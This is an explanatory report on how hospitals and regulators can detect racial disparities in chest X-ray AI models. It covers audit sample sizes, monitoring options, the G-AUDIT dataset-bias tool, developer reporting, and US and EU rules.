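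## What hospitals and regulators can monitor, 2022 to 2026

No one has found a reliable way to stop race information from affecting diagnoses, so hospitals have to watch for the harm it might do. The usual safeguard is a radiologist who checks the model's output. Radiologists can catch many of a model's mistakes, but they cannot tell from a mistake whether race contributed to it.

### What a radiologist can catch

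Suppose a model misses disease in 25% of ill Black patients and 19% of ill White patients, the rates that Glocker and colleagues found in Boston. Of 100 ill Black patients, it misses 25, six more than it would at the White patients' rate. A radiologist who checks one of those 25 X-rays can see that the model missed disease, but cannot tell whether it is one of the six extra misses, because the model misses disease in White patients too.

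The difference in how often the model misses illness in Black and White patients appears only in totals, and one person sees too few cases to notice it. If a radiologist reviews 40 ill patients from each group, the model will on average miss ten Black patients and about eight White patients. In roughly three out of ten such samples, it will miss at least as many White patients as Black patients.

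A model can also influence the person who is supposed to check it. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which pathologists used a model to distinguish types of liver cancer and became less accurate when the model was wrong. The paper adds that models often "fail silently" when given an image unlike those in their training data, because they still make a prediction without indicating how uncertain that prediction is.

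Even large failures can escape notice in daily work. According to the same review, hundreds of hospitals used a commercial model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Researchers at Michigan Medicine added up the model's results and found that it had missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alarms for 18% of all hospitalised patients. The company overhauled the model because these findings were published, not because of any planned monitoring.

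### What a subgroup audit needs

A subgroup audit compares a model's error rates across groups of patients. It requires a record of each patient's race, a diagnosis to check the model against, and enough ill patients in each group.

Race is often missing from the data. According to Gichoya and colleagues, only two of 23 chest X-ray datasets reported race or ethnicity, and some countries prohibit collecting it. Wrong entries also make gaps between racial groups look smaller. If staff record one in ten Black patients as White and one in ten White patients as Black, and the groups are equally large, a true gap of 6 percentage points appears as 4.8.

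To measure how often a model misses disease, a hospital needs diagnoses that are independent of the model. Suppose it relies on reports by radiologists who saw the model's output and noticed only 60% of the diseases it missed. Of 100 ill Black patients, the model finds 75 and the radiologists find another 15, so the records list 90 ill patients, 15 of whom the model missed. The measured miss rate is 17% instead of 25%. For White patients it is 12% instead of 19%, so the measured gap shrinks from 6 points to about 4. The hospital could avoid this error by using a CT scan from the same day, or a second reading by someone who has not seen the model's output.

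Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI-based products*, give a formula for the number of ill patients needed in each group:

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. For error rates of 25% and 19%, n is 746.

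A hospital has to take many more X-rays than that to collect enough from ill Black patients. The next table uses the disease rates given earlier and counts one X-ray per patient. It assumes that 18% of X-rays come from Black patients and 78% from White patients, roughly as in MIMIC-CXR.

| | Any finding | Effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rates to tell apart | 25% and 19% | 21% and 16% |
| X-rays showing the disease, per group | 746 | 945 |
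| All X-rays needed to reach that number for Black patients | 6,500 | 32,000 |
| All X-rays needed if the audit uses every White patient | 3,800 | 17,600 |

The last row is lower because the hospital has far more White patients than the formula requires. The hospital can therefore estimate their error rate more precisely and needs fewer Black patients, about 440 for any finding. At 100 chest X-rays a day, it would need more than a month to detect the gap for any finding and about six months for effusion. Comparing smaller groups, such as Black women over 80, would take much longer.

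An audit needs more X-rays if it includes several from the same patient. A model that misses a disease in one of a patient's X-rays will often miss it in the next, so the second adds less information. If every patient has four X-rays and the errors within a patient have a correlation of 0.5, the audit needs 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as many X-rays, or about 16,000 instead of 6,500.

The hospital also has to decide in advance how large a gap requires action. Paul Yi, a radiologist who studies bias in imaging, says in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias* that researchers have not agreed on how to define bias statistically or on what makes a bias clinically significant.

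### When scanners, patients or software change

An audit's results apply only to the conditions in which the hospital carried it out. *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis* attributes model failures in new populations to differences in patients, imaging protocols, scanners and disease prevalence. All of these can also change within one hospital. Gichoya's 2023 review warns that changes in software, equipment or protocols can make a model fail without anyone noticing, because hospitals lack systems for continuous monitoring.

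A new scanner or a change in contrast processing alters the pixel values that the model receives, so its scores may rise or fall even though the model and its threshold stay the same. If the change affects bedside X-rays more than others, it will affect some racial groups more than others.

A change in the mix of patients can alter a model's error rates even if the model stays the same. The invented model described earlier misses 5% of X-rays with an effusion and 28% of those with only other findings. If the share of effusions among ill Black patients falls from 26% to 15%, perhaps because the hospital opens an outpatient clinic, the miss rate for Black patients rises from 22% to about 25%.

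Waiting for new patients is a slow way to detect the effect of a software update. If an update raises the miss rate for Black patients from 25% to 31%, the hospital needs about 880 X-rays of ill Black patients from before the update, and as many from after it, to detect the change. A hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day would need eleven weeks to collect the second set, and the extra missed diagnoses would continue during that time.

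A comparison on the same patients is much faster. If the hospital has kept the raw recordings, it can process them with the old and the new software, run the model on both versions, and see which answers differ. If the update causes six new misses per 100 ill patients and corrects no old ones, about 130 ill Black patients are enough to detect the change. The hospital can test an update to the model in the same way before using it on anyone. The comparison does not work for a new scanner, because the old patients were never imaged on it.

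### Four things to monitor

A hospital could monitor error rates, the model's scores, the race information in its features, or the settings of the images. An alarm has a different meaning in each case:

| What the hospital monitors | Data it needs | What an alarm would mean | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate in each group | Race and independent diagnoses | The model misses disease more often in one group | Whether the cause is race information, the mix of diseases or something else |
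| Share of each group above the threshold | Race | The scores differ between groups or have changed | Whether the diagnoses are wrong |
| How well a probe predicts race | Race and the model's features | The features contain race information | Whether it affects the diagnosis |
| Exposure, view and processing settings | Image records | The images have changed | Whether the change affects the diagnoses |

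Only the first row is a measure of harm to patients, but it is also the slowest. Checking it every month helps less than it might seem, because false alarms accumulate. If there is no gap and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a hospital that runs twelve separate monthly tests has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

The model's scores are available immediately, before anyone knows the diagnosis, but a difference in scores between groups can be correct. In Glocker's Boston data, 36% of Black patients' X-rays and 29% of White patients' had no finding, so a perfect model would have called those shares clear. The real model called about 45% and 35% clear. An alarm triggered by unequal shares would go off even for the perfect model. A sudden change within one group is more informative because it suggests that the model's scoring or the mix of patients has changed.

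A probe for race would flag almost any model, even one that does not use race. Hospitals often cannot run a probe anyway, because companies rarely let outsiders examine a commercial model or its training data. Gichoya's review calls this a "black box inside a black box".

Image settings are the easiest thing to monitor, and a change in them can prompt an audit before diagnoses go wrong. In advice described by Physics World, Yi and his co-authors list scanner brand and model, imaging protocol, view and hospital location as possible confounders. If a hospital records these along with race, it can compare patients with the same view and scanner when it finds a gap between racial groups. If the view causes the gap, the hospital could correct it by setting a separate threshold for each view, as Lotter did.

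An alarm from any of these four sources would not prove that a model uses race. This uncertainty matters less for patients than for anyone trying to repair the model, because a hospital can withdraw the model or change its threshold without knowing why it misses more disease in one group.

### Checking the training data

Developers can also look for risky cues before they train a model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed a tool for this called G-AUDIT, presented in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, March 2025). The paper extends a method from *Data AUDIT* (2023), and the tool attracted press coverage in July and August 2026.

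The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* uses skin images from two clinics to illustrate the problem. One clinic specialises in cancer, has its own camera system, and often puts a ruler next to the growth. A model trained on both clinics' images can learn to associate rulers and a certain image quality with cancer, and then fail on a photograph from a phone.

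G-AUDIT calculates two numbers for each recorded attribute, such as age, camera or clinic. The first, utility, measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y|A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The second, detectability, measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. If the disease itself changes the image, the tool trains a separate network for patients with each diagnosis. Otherwise a network could seem to detect the attribute just by recognising the disease. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut.

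The team tested the tool on 25,331 skin images from a public collection. The attributes with the highest combined scores were the year and the original height and width of the image:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

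The network could detect each image's original height and width even though the team had resized all images to the same dimensions. The original height and width probably reflect which camera or clinic produced the image. To estimate the possible damage, the team added an artificial mark to the images, linked it to the diagnosis about as strongly as these attributes were, and then reversed the link in the test images. The AUC fell by about 0.2.

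Drenkow and colleagues also applied the tool to clinical notes and intensive-care records, but not to X-rays. We estimate that, among Black and White patients in MIMIC-CXR, knowing a patient's race lowers the uncertainty about whether an X-ray shows an effusion from about 0.815 bits to about 0.808. The utility of race is therefore only about 0.007 bits, although its detectability would be very high. The tool might rank race below view position or the presence of a tube.

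Relying on race can do harm even when its utility is low, because a model that slightly lowers Black patients' scores can miss many more of their diagnoses. The tool tests a list of named attributes, so it cannot discover a cue that nobody recorded, although the press described it as finding hidden biases. A person still has to judge whether each attribute is a shortcut or a real sign of disease. A high score for an attribute shows that a model could use it, but a finished model may not.

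### What developers report

Hospitals that cannot run their own audit depend on published tests, which seldom include race. In a review published in June 2026, Walston and colleagues examined 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Only 77 of the studies, covering 52 products, described patients' demographics and gave results by demographic group. Of those 77, 61 were published up to 2023, and fewer than ten of the 61 gave results by race or ethnicity. Studies had not become more likely to report results by group over time. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026) publicised the review in September.

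The team also applied its formula to tests of software for detecting tuberculosis and found that 67% of the datasets were at risk of having too few patients to compare even men and women. One study had 132 patients with tuberculosis, but it would have needed about 140 of each sex to distinguish a detection rate of 95% from one of 85%.

A good overall result does not make up for this. If a group makes up a share x of the ill patients, its lowest possible detection rate is

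1 − (1 − overall detection rate) / x.

In the typical study that reported race, about 9.8% of patients were Black. A model that detected 90% of disease overall could in theory have missed every ill Black patient, and one that detected 95% could have missed about half of them. No model is likely to make all its errors in one group, but readers cannot rule that out from the overall detection rate alone.

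### Rules in the United States

The FDA authorises most imaging models after comparing them with a product already on the market. According to Gichoya's 2023 review, only 4% of 151 imaging products the FDA had cleared by November 2021 came with information on patient demographics. According to the same review, regulators told developers to consider bias without explaining how to test for it, and companies had no incentive to address bias in their first application because they had to apply again whenever they updated a model.

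The FDA has since addressed both points in non-binding guidance. Guidance from December 2024 describes how a company can get planned updates approved in advance. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that developers report how well a model works for different demographic groups, including racial groups, and plan how to monitor it after sale.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act also prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule published in the Federal Register (2024) applies this to "patient care decision support tools", which include tools for screening and diagnosis, according to Fierce Healthcare. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* explains that hospitals using these tools must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination. This duty took effect in May 2025.

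The rule may not cover the models discussed here. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use "input variables or factors" measuring race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and then to reduce the risk from them. A chest X-ray model receives only pixels, so a hospital could argue race is not one of its inputs. The general ban on discriminating through such tools would still apply, but it does not require the hospital to run an audit.

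In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed in June that the rest of the rule, including the section on decision tools, remains in force.

In July 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) narrowed a related set of rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. These rules had also covered disparate impact, meaning practices that unintentionally harm a racial group. HHS now enforces Title VI only against intentional discrimination, and treats statistical disparities as one kind of evidence of intent. It argued that the old rules encouraged hospitals to base decisions on race to avoid investigation.

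This matters for imaging models because a racial gap in missed diagnoses is typically unintended. LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, notes that the change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557 relies on Title VI for its ban on racial discrimination, so it is unclear whether an unintended gap still violates Section 1557. A hospital that set a different threshold for each race might also be accused of deliberately treating patients differently. Setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view would make that accusation less likely.

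The rules leave most of the practical work to hospitals. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the health sector asked HHS for help evaluating AI tools.

### Rules in the European Union

European developers face an additional problem because data on racial or ethnic origin has special legal protection. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk AI systems, which include many diagnostic models, use such data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the permitted storage period ends.

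The Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. It also proposed extending the exception in Article 10(5), which as first adopted covers only developers, to organisations that use AI systems, such as hospitals.

The exception allows a developer to use records of patients' race or ethnicity, but it does not require hospitals to collect them. Where hospitals do not collect them, a developer would have to ask patients directly or test the model on data from another country, where the patients, scanners and racial categories may be different.
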